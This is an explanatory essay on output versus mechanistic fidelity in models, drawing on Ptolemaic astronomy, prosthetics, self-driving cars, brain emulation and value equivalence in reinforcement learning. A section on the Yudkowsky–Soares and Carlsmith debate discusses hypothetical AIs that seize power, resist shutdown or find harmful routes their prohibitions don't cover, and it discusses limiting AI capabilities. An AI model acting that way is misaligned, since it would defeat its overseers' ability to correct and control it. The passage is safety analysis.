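# How closely a learned model must match the mechanism behind a task, judged by prosthetics and self-driving cars

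## What it means for a model to match a mechanism

A model can correctly describe what a system does but be wrong about how the system does it. Philosophers of science have long argued over how much that matters. Engineers now face the same question with learned models, whose parameters are fitted to data rather than set by a designer, and with devices that do the job of an ear, a leg or a driver. In this debate, a mechanism is the parts of a system and the causal relations among them that produce its behaviour.

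Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, left the standard example of good predictions from a wrong mechanism. He put a motionless Earth in the middle. Each planet rode on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger one, the deferent. If the large circle has radius R and turns at speed Ω, and the small one has radius r and turns at speed ω, the planet's position at time t, seen from Earth, is roughly

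x = R cos(Ωt) + r cos(ωt),  y = R sin(Ωt) + r sin(ωt).

An astronomer who fits the constants in Ptolemy's theory to old observations can calculate a planet's direction for any later date, including the weeks when it appears to stop and move backwards. Astronomers in thirteenth-century Toledo used the theory to compute a set of tables. Three hundred years later, the astronomer Tycho Brahe checked the Sun's position against them. The tables were off by more than a third of a degree in only two of 73 comparisons, according to the notebook figures in Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*.

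Ptolemy's circles can't predict where a spacecraft will go after it fires its engine for a minute. An astronomer sets the circles' constants by watching one body for years, and nobody has watched this spacecraft. The scheme also contains only angles and rates of turning, with no forces or masses, so it can't represent the engine's effect. In Newton's mechanics, the Sun gives every body an acceleration of GM/d² towards it, where M is the Sun's mass, d is the distance and G is a constant. A navigator who knows the craft's position and velocity when the engine stops can use this to calculate the rest of the path.

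Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, draw a similar contrast between two much better theories. They note that Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not explain why planets follow ellipses, and could not be used for problems other than trajectories. Newton derived the ellipses, and much else, from his laws of motion.

### Two kinds of fidelity

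Output fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match those of its target, the system it models, over a stated range of inputs. Mechanistic fidelity is how closely the model's internal parts and causal relations correspond to the target's. Both come in degrees, and Ptolemy's scheme is a good example.

Ptolemy's mechanism was partly right. Its geometry was largely sound, but it lacked the Sun's pull. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, points out that if planets moved in perfect circles, Ptolemy's two circles would reproduce the view from Earth exactly. One circle is the planet's true motion round the Sun, and the other is Earth's own motion with the sign reversed. The model's outputs were also uneven in accuracy. Ptolemy could measure the planets' angles but not their distances, so he fitted the angles. His model of the Moon gives reasonable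 directions but implies that the Moon's distance varies almost by a factor of two, so the Moon should visibly swell and shrink over the month, which it does not. According to Science News' *Eclipses show wrong physics can give right results*, Ptolemy's system could in principle predict when an eclipse would come, but accurate maps of where the shadow would fall required Newton's gravity.

The choice of range can even decide which of two models looks better. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre, a large step towards the true mechanism, but kept circular motion. Tycho compared his measurements of longitude with both Copernicus's and Ptolemy's predictions 301 times. Copernicus came closer in 51 of 59 comparisons for Mars, but Ptolemy came closer in 54 of 73 for the Sun. Ptolemy also came closer on the latitudes of the outer planets, 84 to 46. Inference concludes that Copernicus was superior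 on balance, and he led across all the longitudes, 172 to 122. Without Mars, though, his lead shrinks to 121 to 115, so the overall result depends a lot on which bodies Tycho chose to observe.

A model's output can also become more accurate while its mechanism stays just as wrong. Ptolemy knew that planets speed up and slow down, so he moved the centre of the large circle away from Earth and made the motion uniform around the equant, a third point the same distance beyond the centre. Rushkin calculates that these equal offsets match the true motion to first order in the orbit's eccentricity (how far an ellipse departs from a circle), and that offsets in a ratio of 5 to 3 would have matched it to second order, giving better tables from the same mechanism. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) likens circles on circles to an early Fourier transform, the technique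 of building up a curve by adding circular motions of different sizes and speeds. With enough circles an astronomer can approximate any smooth path, so a good fit is weak evidence that anything in the sky moves in circles.

A claim of mechanistic fidelity should specify the level of detail. Linssen and Koene (2025), who want computer models of brains to copy internal workings as well as behaviour, illustrate this with weather forecasting in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*. One forecaster might use a simple statistical model of temperature and rainfall on previous days, while another might run a detailed simulation of atmospheric currents. Their forecasts might be similar on ordinary days, giving them about the same output fidelity, but only the simulation has parts that correspond to moving air. Even this correspondence is limited, because a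 weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and averages what happens inside each one, so it can be faithful about storms without having any part that corresponds to a raindrop.

Brain models raise the same issue on a larger scale. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Linssen and Koene cite, considered eleven levels of detail for a brain model, from individual molecules up to a single equation for a whole population of neurons. No level is correct in general. Linssen and Koene expect more detailed mechanistic models to predict better and to cope better with situations they weren't tuned for, but they don't test this. They acknowledge that extra detail requires more data, since every added parameter has to be estimated, and a detailed model with badly measured parameters could easily do worse than a crude one.

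### The mechanism replaced and the environment

A device can work nothing like the mechanism it replaces and still need an accurate model of its environment. The replaced mechanism is the natural system whose job the device takes over. The environment is the part of the world in which the device acts and whose responses determine whether it succeeds. A spacecraft, for example, does not have to resemble a planet, but its navigators have to model gravity accurately. Much of the argument about prosthetics and self-driving cars goes wrong because it misses this distinction.

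A motorised prosthetic leg can replace muscle, tendon, bone and nerve with a motor, a damper and a small computer, none of which works like a muscle. Its environment includes the floor, the stairs, the kerb and the wearer, whose weight lands on it and whose hip swings it forward. If the controller is timed for a heel strike a tenth of a second later than the real one, the wearer may fall, however lifelike the knee is. The knowledge of the ground and the wearer built into the leg must be accurate, but it need not take the form of an explicit world model, meaning an internal model that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. A designer who picks the right stiffness for a spring has put some of that knowledge into the hardware.

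A self-driving car replaces a human driver's eyes, brain, hands and habits. Its environment is the road and everything on it. The car is a harder case than a prosthetic leg because its environment is full of human drivers. The car's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, may work nothing like that of the driver it replaces, but the car still has to account for human driving in the traffic around it. For example, it has to anticipate whether the van in the next lane is about to cut in, and some model of how people drive is very useful for that.

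A car that drives well without a brain-like controller is therefore not evidence that a car can manage with a poor model of traffic. A crash caused by misjudging a lorry also doesn't show that the controller should have been more like a brain. Ptolemy's circles were only a model of the environment and didn't replace any mechanism, so their failure with spacecraft bears only on how closely a model must match the environment.

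### Shifts, interventions and causal models

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. For example, a prosthetic leg tuned on dry laboratory floors may be used on wet leaves, and a car trained in a desert city may be driven in snow. Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes, so situations that were rare in the training data become common. At other times the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same sensor reading now precedes something different. More data from the original conditions can help with a changed mix if it includes the rare situations, but it helps little when the relation has changed.

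An intervention sets a variable from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. In the textbook example, rain often follows when a barometer's needle falls, so a forecaster can rely on the needle, but pushing it down by hand does not bring rain. In the usual notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(rain | needle low) is the chance of rain given that the needle is low, and P(rain | do(needle low)) is the chance of rain given that somebody has made it low. The two numbers can be far apart even when every past observation is accurate. A causal model predicts what would happen if somebody set a variable, as well as which variables go together. For the barometer, it needs an arrow from air pressure to the needle, another from air pressure to rain, and none from the needle to rain.

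Firing a spacecraft's engine is also an intervention, on the craft's velocity, and Ptolemy's system of circles has no velocity variable to set. Many distribution shifts are interventions by someone else, such as a road crew moving a lane or a patient buying shoes with a higher heel.

Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, quotes Pearl's view that "causal questions can never be answered from data alone" and require a model of the process that generated the data. Experimental data can still help answer them. For example, records of an experiment in which somebody moved barometer needles would show whether moving them changes the weather. But to use the records this way, an analyst has to know that somebody moved the needles, which is already knowledge of the process. There are theorems on the separate question of whether a system that copes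 with enough such interventions must have learned a causal model.

A mechanistic model doesn't guarantee correct predictions beyond the data either. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier trusted Newton's law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also drifted, and astronomers postulated another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. But Vulcan didn't exist. Newton's law was slightly wrong, and the drift was explained only when Einstein's general relativity replaced it. Newton's law had worked well beyond the data astronomers had, but they couldn't tell from its earlier successes where it would fail.

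### Friedman's "as if"

The best-known defence of models with false assumptions is Milton Friedman's 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to cover, and that false assumptions don't count against it. He gave the example of an expert billiard player, whose shots an observer could predict well by supposing that he works out the angles and solves the equations of motion. The player doesn't do this, but he plays as if he did. Friedman said that firms likewise behave as if they calculated how to maximise profit, and that it doesn't matter that few businessmen would recognise the calculation.

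Physicists sometimes take the same view. "The ultimate goal of any scientist is prediction," the physicist Hong Qin told SciTechDaily, adding that someone who could predict an orbit perfectly would not need Newton's laws.

Daniel Hausman's *Why Look Under the Hood?* (1992) makes what has become a standard objection to Friedman, using the example of buying a used car. The buyer cares only about how the car will drive, but a sensible one still opens the bonnet, because a road test covers a few miles on one afternoon and the buyer wants to know how the car will run next winter. On Friedman's reasoning, the road test should be enough. That would be true if past performance settled future performance in all conditions. Because it doesn't, the parts are evidence of how the car will drive.

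This seems right, but it concedes something to Friedman, because it gives a reason to care about mechanism only where a model will be used beyond the conditions of its test. An almanac maker who will only be asked about the familiar planets can keep the circles. Friedman himself allowed that assumptions can help to specify the conditions under which a theory should hold, which brings him closer to Hausman than the slogan suggests. They leave open how much performance testing could make up for never examining how a model works, and an argument about method cannot settle that for prosthetic legs or self-driving cars.

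### Performing, predicting and explaining

Friedman was writing about prediction, but people who apply his argument to devices usually care about whether the device does its job. Performing a task, predicting a system and explaining it are separate aims, and success at one is often poor evidence of success at the others.

Sanjuán reports a list of proposed tests for machine understanding that separates four abilities: predicting a phenomenon, achieving one's objectives with it, explaining it, and creating or recreating it. Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. A prosthetic foot made of a carbon-fibre spring works for walking but makes no predictions. A statistical model may predict well when drivers change lanes, yet be unable to steer a car. Seismologists can explain earthquakes by the slipping of faults, but they cannot predict the day of the next one.

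Performance, prediction and explanation also require different kinds of match. To perform well, a device needs the right outputs only where they affect success. A prosthetic knee can bend at an odd angle in mid-swing as long as the toe clears the ground, but the same angle would be an error in a model meant to predict a natural knee. Prediction requires output fidelity across the range the forecaster cares about, and explanation requires mechanistic fidelity at the level of detail the question is about.

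*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) illustrates the gap between the last two with a thought experiment. An inventor presents Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron, with a mechanical neural network that draws a smooth path through the recorded positions of the planets. The question is whether such a machine could have achieved the understanding that Kepler did, though the answer would hardly have mattered for the imperial almanac.

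Neuroscientists train artificial neural networks that recognise objects about as people do and that also predict the activity of real neurons. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner argue that understanding requires more than this. On their account, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can make rough predictions without exact calculation, answer a broad range of questions about it, and intervene on it or at least describe the interventions. Training a network does not by itself give anyone that ability, because it is often unclear how the network's internal structure produces its outputs and how that structure relates to the brain. They think later analysis of the network can supply what is missing, so they reject the idea that neuroscientists must trade understanding for predictive success. Until someone does that analysis, a close match between the network's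 outputs and a brain's leaves open whether the two work in the same way.

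## How artificial ears, limbs and cars have been used as arguments

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues from artificial ears and eyes to artificial brains. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy in which whole brain emulations do almost all the work. These are computer models of particular people's brains that reproduce their internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, quotes the central passage before disagreeing with it. Hanson's argument there runs roughly like this:

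1. The brain's main job is to turn incoming signals into changes of state and outgoing signals, and evolution made this processing robust and efficient.
2. The physical variables that carry the signals are therefore largely isolated from everything else going on in brain tissue.
3. Ears and eyes show the same isolation, which is why engineers could build artificial ones that let deaf people hear and blind people see.
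4. A brain's signal processing is the sum of the signal processing of its cells.
5. So a machine that reproduces what each cell does with its signals will reproduce what the brain does, and its builders can leave out the rest of the biology.

Hanson's emulation still has to match much of the brain's mechanism, since it copies the brain cell by cell. He thinks its builders can leave out the chemistry that doesn't affect the signals, and any theory of what the signals are for. He explained the second omission to the science journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by describing two ways to run an old program on a new computer. A programmer can watch the program, guess how it works and write a new version. Or she can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the program without understanding it. He told Horgan that cheap enough computers,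 detailed enough scans and good enough models of each cell type would probably all arrive within about a century.

Hanson's argument depends mainly on the claim about isolation. If a hormone or a slow chemical change alters what a cell does with its inputs, the builders have to find it and put it in the model. The ear is a favourable case for Hanson, because the designers of cochlear implants already knew that the cochlea sorts sound by frequency and passes each band to its own stretch of the auditory nerve. They could also ask patients what they heard, and the patients' brains could learn to use a crude signal. If a device replaces the whole brain, no other brain can make up for its faults. The software comparison is favourable too, because people who write emulators have a manual listing every instruction the old chip can carry out, and nobody has such a manual for a neuron.

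David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, gives a reason for isolation that doesn't depend on ears. In the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), he argues that because people react quickly, single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse, so all other fast signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes. He concludes that the brain processes information in its membranes and synapses, and that a builder can ignore gene regulation and most of what is inside the cell.

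Dalrymple thinks people often conclude too much from this. He says a map of the membranes and their connections isn't enough, because many kinds of protein in the membranes shape each cell's electrical response. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be an obstacle to the project, and about 30% confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be. The argument from speed shows that slow chemistry can't take part in a single quick reaction, but a process that takes hours could still determine in advance how strongly a neuron responds.

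### From a piece of brain to a whole one

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation", argues from a device that works inside the brain. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he cited Ted Berger's artificial hippocampus as a proof of principle. The hippocampus is a region needed for forming memories, and Berger's device is meant to stand in for part of it. Berger treats the tissue as a black box, recording the signals that go in and come out and fitting a formula to them. Engineers call this system identification. The formula is a Volterra expansion, which for one input x and one output y is

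y(t) = k₀ + ∫ k₁(τ) x(t−τ) dτ + ∬ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) x(t−τ₁) x(t−τ₂) dτ₁ dτ₂ + …

In this formula, k₁ is the current effect of an input that arrived τ seconds ago, and k₂ is the extra effect that two earlier inputs have together. No term corresponds to a cell or a synapse, so the model could reproduce the outputs closely while matching almost none of the mechanism inside the box.

Koene then extends the argument from a small piece of brain to the whole brain. He reasons that if a fitted formula can replace a small piece, and engineers can divide the brain into such pieces and record the signals between them, then they can replace the pieces one at a time and connect the replacements. He compares this to testing an unknown computer chip, where the engineer cares whether each voltage is above or below a threshold and ignores the heat the chip gives off.

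This depends on the replacements still working when they are all connected to each other. Berger fits his formula to tissue that receives normal inputs from a living brain. In a brain made only of formulas, each one would receive slightly wrong inputs from its neighbours and pass on slightly wrong outputs, and the errors could grow as they circulated. Koene treated this as an open question. He proposed several research projects to Muehlhauser, including one to divide a piece of tissue into small subsystems and show that models of them could reconstruct the function of the whole. He called his view of how much detail an emulation would need "strictly a hunch". He expected the timing of spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons send, to be enough in many places, and data such as receptor types to be necessary in others.

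### Copying behaviour and skipping the neuroscience

A proposal called "Lo-Fi Uploading" would leave out both the cells and the boxes. A member of the workshop group that proposed it described it in a comment under Byrnes's post. The group agreed with Byrnes that a model built up from detailed neuroscience would be far too complex and expensive, and concluded that builders should aim directly for the same behaviour.

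The plan relies on distillation, which means training a network to reproduce another system's outputs. According to the comment, a large and informative record of a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encodes the system's structure, so a network trained on it can recover some of that structure. The commenter's example is a network trained to match pictures with captions, which partly distils the visual systems of the people who wrote the captions.

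The group would start with a mouse. Engineers would record the animal and its enclosure with cameras and sensors, and use the data to train a network that controls a simulated mouse body in a simulated enclosure. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans, and combine the two. The plan doesn't strictly require neuroscience, though the commenter expects neuroscience to help in choosing the network's architecture.

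*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to discuss how much of a brain's structure can be recovered from behaviour. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. So if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model will probably make one up. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there.

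The mouse data would be much richer than a diary, and the scans might record memories that the mouse never acted on. But to read those memories, the second network would have to learn how brains store memories in general from examples of other mice acting on theirs. Byrnes has raised a related problem with imitating people from brain recordings, because human motivation depends heavily on things like pain, hunger and hormone levels that are hard to record. How much these losses matter depends on the network's purpose. The commenter wants safe and useful AI, and a network could be both without having anyone's childhood memories.

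### Knowing what to leave out

Byrnes thinks an emulation can work without copying everything in the brain. He would like researchers to work out the brain's learning algorithms, write them as readable code with variables named "value function" and "prediction error", and then load in the data from one person's scanned brain. That code could leave out a great deal of cell biology. But he doubts that anyone can build a working brain by characterising neurons and connecting them up without knowing what they are for. He and his opponents agree that the work should begin with a human connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

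One of his eight examples is the release of milk. While a baby suckles, the oxytocin neurons in part of the hypothalamus fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which triggers the release of milk. In a book that Byrnes quotes, Gareth Leng, a neuroscientist whose group studied these cells, writes that they fired in synchrony even though neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. Explaining this took another twenty years. In Leng's 2008 computational model, the cells release oxytocin and another class of chemicals, endocannabinoids, from their dendrites, the branches that textbooks treat as inputs. The chemicals then spread through the surrounding tissue to other cells.

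Describing what the cells do was easy by comparison. An engineer who only wanted to produce milk could build a pump that gives a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, without knowing anything about dendrites. Leng's group knew exactly which behaviour they were trying to reproduce, and the cells were unusually accessible. Byrnes infers that reproducing behaviour from the properties of neurons would be much harder for someone who didn't know what the behaviour was supposed to be.

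In another of Byrnes's examples, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later avoids that food in future. He says it forms no aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or only after several days. In a 2015 paper he cites, Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely reason in the insular cortex, a brain region involved in taste. A new taste starts two molecular processes there after 15 to 30 minutes. One winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that these neurons depend only on what happened in the last few seconds might be unable to make sense of the measurements.

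The taste example also shows that understanding a mechanism can make its model smaller. Suppose an engineer fits Koene's kind of formula to one of these neurons, dividing time into one-second steps. The number of separate values to estimate in k₂ grows from 55 with a ten-second window to about 415 million with an eight-hour window. An engineer who knows about the two molecular processes could keep the short window and add two slowly changing variables.

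Byrnes believes that human learning mainly involves changes in and around synapses, and he thinks researchers who place it mainly in the cell nucleus go much too far. Still, he doesn't think a builder can safely ignore changes in the nucleus, such as genes switching on and off. If she leaves them out and the simulation goes wrong, she can't tell whether the omission is the cause. If she knows what they do in a particular circuit, she can judge the effect of leaving them out and look for a workaround. Even if the simulation works well, she can't say how accurately she has to reproduce a part without knowing what the part is for.

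Prosthetics designers leave blood vessels out of an artificial leg because they know that blood vessels feed living tissue, and the leg has none. Linssen and Koene similarly suggest that a brain emulation might leave out the effects of a limited supply of oxygen in the blood, and might even be better without them.

Byrnes's examples are weaker as a forecast. The oxytocin story shows how long one line of research took to find a mechanism, but not how long the work would take with a complete wiring diagram and automated fitting. Byrnes also acknowledges that Dalrymple, who has worked on emulating a small worm's nervous system, remains hopeful about doing the same for human brains.

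Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle which biological details matter. They propose collecting as much functional, structural and molecular data as possible from individual worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies to find out which details a faithful emulation needs. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* also reverses Byrnes's order, arguing that neuroscientists will come to understand brains by building them. This approach seems reasonable for a fruit fly, since researchers can compare the model with as many living flies as they like. But an emulation of a person would have to match that individual, and the usual plan for mapping a brain destroys it, leaving no living brain to compare with the model.

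### A prosthesis for the whole brain

Linssen and Koene also use the prosthesis analogy, but set a much stricter standard for the device. They call an emulation a neuroprosthetic of the original brain, comparable to a device that takes over from a limb or an organ. Yet they require it to share the brain's mechanism, so that it copes with situations missing from the data used to build it. Prosthetic legs work without muscle, so the analogy supports the idea of taking over a function but not the requirement to share the mechanism.

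The demand has to rest on the range of situations instead. A knee's designer can list most of what the knee will have to handle, such as level ground, slopes, stairs and sitting down, but nobody can write such a list for a person's life. Linssen and Koene propose testing an emulation with mazes, memory tasks, card-sorting puzzles and questions about the person's own past, and they would expect the emulation of a dyslexic person to be dyslexic. However, they describe even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but "not sufficient". In one of their examples, checks on a reconstruction of a fruit-fly larva's brain suggest that it missed some synapses. Similar gaps in a human reconstruction could erase memories, and a tester would notice only by asking about those memories.

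### Aeroplanes and teenage drivers

In a well-known passage of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig remark that people achieved artificial flight once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine can do what an animal does without working the same way. Russell and Norvig suggest that researchers should likewise study the principles of intelligence rather than try to duplicate an example of it.

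The argument is sound, but it applies only to the mechanism being replaced. The Wrights dropped the flapping and the feathers, but they still modelled the air carefully. When published figures for the lift on a wing didn't match how their gliders performed, they built a wind tunnel and tested around two hundred wing shapes. They also still watched birds. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings.

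Both sides of the debate cite self-driving cars. One side argues that driving doesn't require copying the brain, because a task that once required a human brain is now done on some public roads by software very unlike one. This argument depends on what counts as driving. A car that handles one mapped city in good weather shows only that software can do that much of a driver's job.

Some people on the other side point to the amount of practice needed. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems for years on data from billions of miles. They conclude that the brain contains an important learning mechanism that engineers haven't found, and that learned models will fall short until somebody reproduces it. This argument depends on whether the two amounts of practice are comparable.

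Byrnes calls it "apples-and-oranges" to compare a self-driving car's billion miles with a teenager's 30 hours of lessons, because the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. Critics have sometimes taken him to be making the argument he rejects here. At 30 miles an hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, which is about a million times as long as the lessons. Eighteen years at 16 waking hours a day come to about 105,000 hours. Counting all of them reduces the ratio to about 300, though most of those hours had nothing to do with roads.

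Byrnes's own argument allows for the teenager's childhood. He says that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one existed, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The critic he was answering replied that such a system might be too big to run on a car's computer. The critic gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied driving, though it would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Byrnes doesn't accept that size is the obstacle.

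Byrnes's argument is about how a driver learns the skill, while cars that already drive themselves are evidence about how a driver performs it, so his argument could be right even though such cars exist. Slow learning is also less of a problem for a company than for a family, because the company trains the software once and copies it to every car.

### Safe on the inputs that occur

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about what AI systems want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AIs strange, inhuman drives, and that sufficiently powerful AIs with such drives would take over the world. Carlsmith's reply, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), accepts that the drives may well be strange. He says developers need an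 AI that follows instructions safely, which means turning down any real opportunity to seize power or resist being shut down, rather than one whose values they would trust to shape the entire future. The AI's reasons for turning down those opportunities don't have to be human.

Carlsmith says that safe AI could be like image classifiers. Small changes to a picture that would fool no person can make a classifier give an absurd answer, so classifiers evidently don't see as people do. They can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those in their training data. Carlsmith thinks the same could be true of safe AI because what matters is how it behaves on the dangerous inputs it actually receives.

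Developers would have to predict that behaviour from safer tests, because they can't give the AI a real chance to take over, and Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make the prediction harder. The classifier comparison also leaves out a danger he discusses elsewhere in the essay. A classifier doesn't search for pictures it will get wrong, but an AI pursuing a long-term goal searches for ways to reach it, and might find a harmful one that its prohibitions don't cover. For example, an AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying. Carlsmith's answer is partly to limit what the AI can do, so that fewer such routes exist. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people.

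Yudkowsky had considered a closely related question about brains. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, asks how someone could instruct a powerful AI to scan a person's brain and run a simulation of it that wouldn't be psychotic. An exact copy is out of the question, because the brain is almost certainly chaotic and tiny differences would grow. He therefore calls a simulation S of a process D "adequate" if using S gives nearly the same expected value as using D. In symbols,

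|E[V | use S] − E[V | use D]| ≤ ε,

where V is the value of the results and ε is a small tolerance.

This definition depends on what people care about. Yudkowsky points out that someone could equally describe the brain as computing whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even, and nobody would mind if a simulation got that wrong. But a slight bias in how the simulation handles serotonin might turn a decent person into a psychopath.

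The serotonin example shows why it isn't enough to check each part separately. Suppose each of n synapses releases an amount that is off by a small error δ. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically about δ√n. If they all go the same way, the total is δn. The McGovern Institute at MIT puts the number of connections in a human brain at more than 100 trillion. With 100 trillion synapses, the total would be ten million times larger if the errors all went the same way, even though each synapse was just as accurate.

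In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a test based on outputs. One system builds the model, and an equally capable one tries to tell the model from the original by its behaviour. Christiano thought this would probably work if the systems were powerful and the difference mattered, but he expected Yudkowsky to think it far too hard to rely on. Yudkowsky hoped to check neurons, synapses and small groups of them instead. His reasons were ethical as well as technical, since testing millions of whole simulated brains for ten seconds each might mean creating and killing millions of people. He defines adequacy only by results, but he wants the model to match the brain's mechanism at a small scale as a way of securing those results.

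### What makes an analogy a good argument

The philosopher Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) distinguishes two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are similarities between the two cases, such as echoes in sound and reflections in light. Vertical relations are the causal connections within each case. On her account, similarities support a conclusion only if they are causally connected to the feature being inferred and the two cases don't differ in anything essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) develops this into a test in which the arguer must state the connection in the familiar case, then give some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new one.

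Nineteenth-century physicists drew a wrong conclusion from a good analogy between sound and light. Both reflect, bend round obstacles and interfere, and sound needs air to travel through, so physicists inferred that light must also travel through a medium, which they called the ether. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether and detected none. Sound and light share those behaviours because both are waves, but sound needs air because a sound wave is a movement of the air.

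Applying the test to Hanson's argument means finding out why artificial ears work. If they work because the ear's signals are isolated from the rest of its biology, they give some support to his claim about brains. If they work because the designers knew what the cochlea does and the patient's brain adapts to the device, they support Byrnes at least as much. Byrnes says the builders of an emulation would lack such knowledge, and emulating a whole brain leaves no patient's brain to adapt.

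Carlsmith's comparison needs a similar explanation of why classifiers are reliable. If they are reliable because ordinary photographs rarely contain the patterns that fool them, the comparison holds only for an AI that won't look for the equivalent patterns in its own rules. Byrnes's examples come from real brains, so they are directly relevant to brain emulation. Anyone using them to argue that a prosthetic leg needs artificial muscle would have to show that the leg's designers, like the builders of an emulation, don't know which parts of the original they can leave out.

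## Theory on how much a model may leave out

Designers who know what each part of an ear or a leg does can decide which parts to omit. A related body of theory deals with what a system can omit from its model of the environment. The system can leave out details that don't affect the task, and feedback can correct the errors that missing details cause. A system trained on enough examples can often rely on cases close to the new one instead of a general rule. Each of these three approaches works only under certain conditions.

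### Getting only the values right

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from rewards. Some systems also learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Engineers usually train such a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, regardless of how the planner will use it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this wastes the model's limited capacity. They require only that the model give the right answers in the calculations the planner will do.

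Those calculations are about value, the total reward a policy can expect from a given state, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. To find a policy's values, a planner can start from any guess v and repeatedly apply the Bellman operator:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)]

Here s is the current state, A is the action that policy π picks, r is the reward and S′ is the next state. The repeated updates converge on the policy's true values. A learned model has its own rewards and its own probabilities for the next state, so it has its own operator, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

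T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

It can be wrong about everything else.

Suppose a robot is either near its charger or far from it, on a floor that is either red or blue. That makes four states. "Near" pays 1 and ends the task. From "far", the robot gets near with probability 0.8 at each step and otherwise stays far. The floor keeps its colour, and γ is 0.9. A planner that merges the colours has only two states to deal with. The value of "near" is 1, and

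V(far) = 0.9 × [0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V(far)],

so V(far) = 0.72/0.82, or about 0.88. The full model with four states gives the same answer on either floor, so merging the colours costs nothing.

Now suppose the owner changes the task so that "near" gives a reward only on a red floor. The true value of "far" is still 0.88 on red, but it is 0 on blue. The merged model has a single "far" state, so it must give both colours the same value. If the robot has spent half its time on each colour, that value will be about 0.44, which is wrong for both. More experience won't help, because the model doesn't represent floor colour.

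A model can also keep all four states and get the colours wrong, for example by giving the floor a random colour at every step. That model is value equivalent for the original task, and so are many others. From "far" on a red floor, a model has to give four probabilities that add up to 1, and the original task requires only that the two for "near" add up to 0.8. Adding the red-floor task's values to 𝒱 also requires the expected value of the next state to be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.98. The probability of reaching "near" on red can't exceed 0.8, and the probability of staying "far" on red can't exceed 0.2. Only a model in which the floor stays red gives the right total, so in this small world one extra function rules out every model that gets the colours wrong.

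Larger worlds take more functions to pin down the true model. With S states and A actions, a table of transition probabilities has (S − 1)SA numbers that can vary freely. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model has to be value equivalent for m independent policies and k independent functions, at most S(SA − mk) can still vary. For 100 states and 4 actions, the table has 39,600 free numbers. Four policies and 50 functions leave at most 20,000. With the same four policies and 100 functions, none are left, and the only value-equivalent model is the true one.

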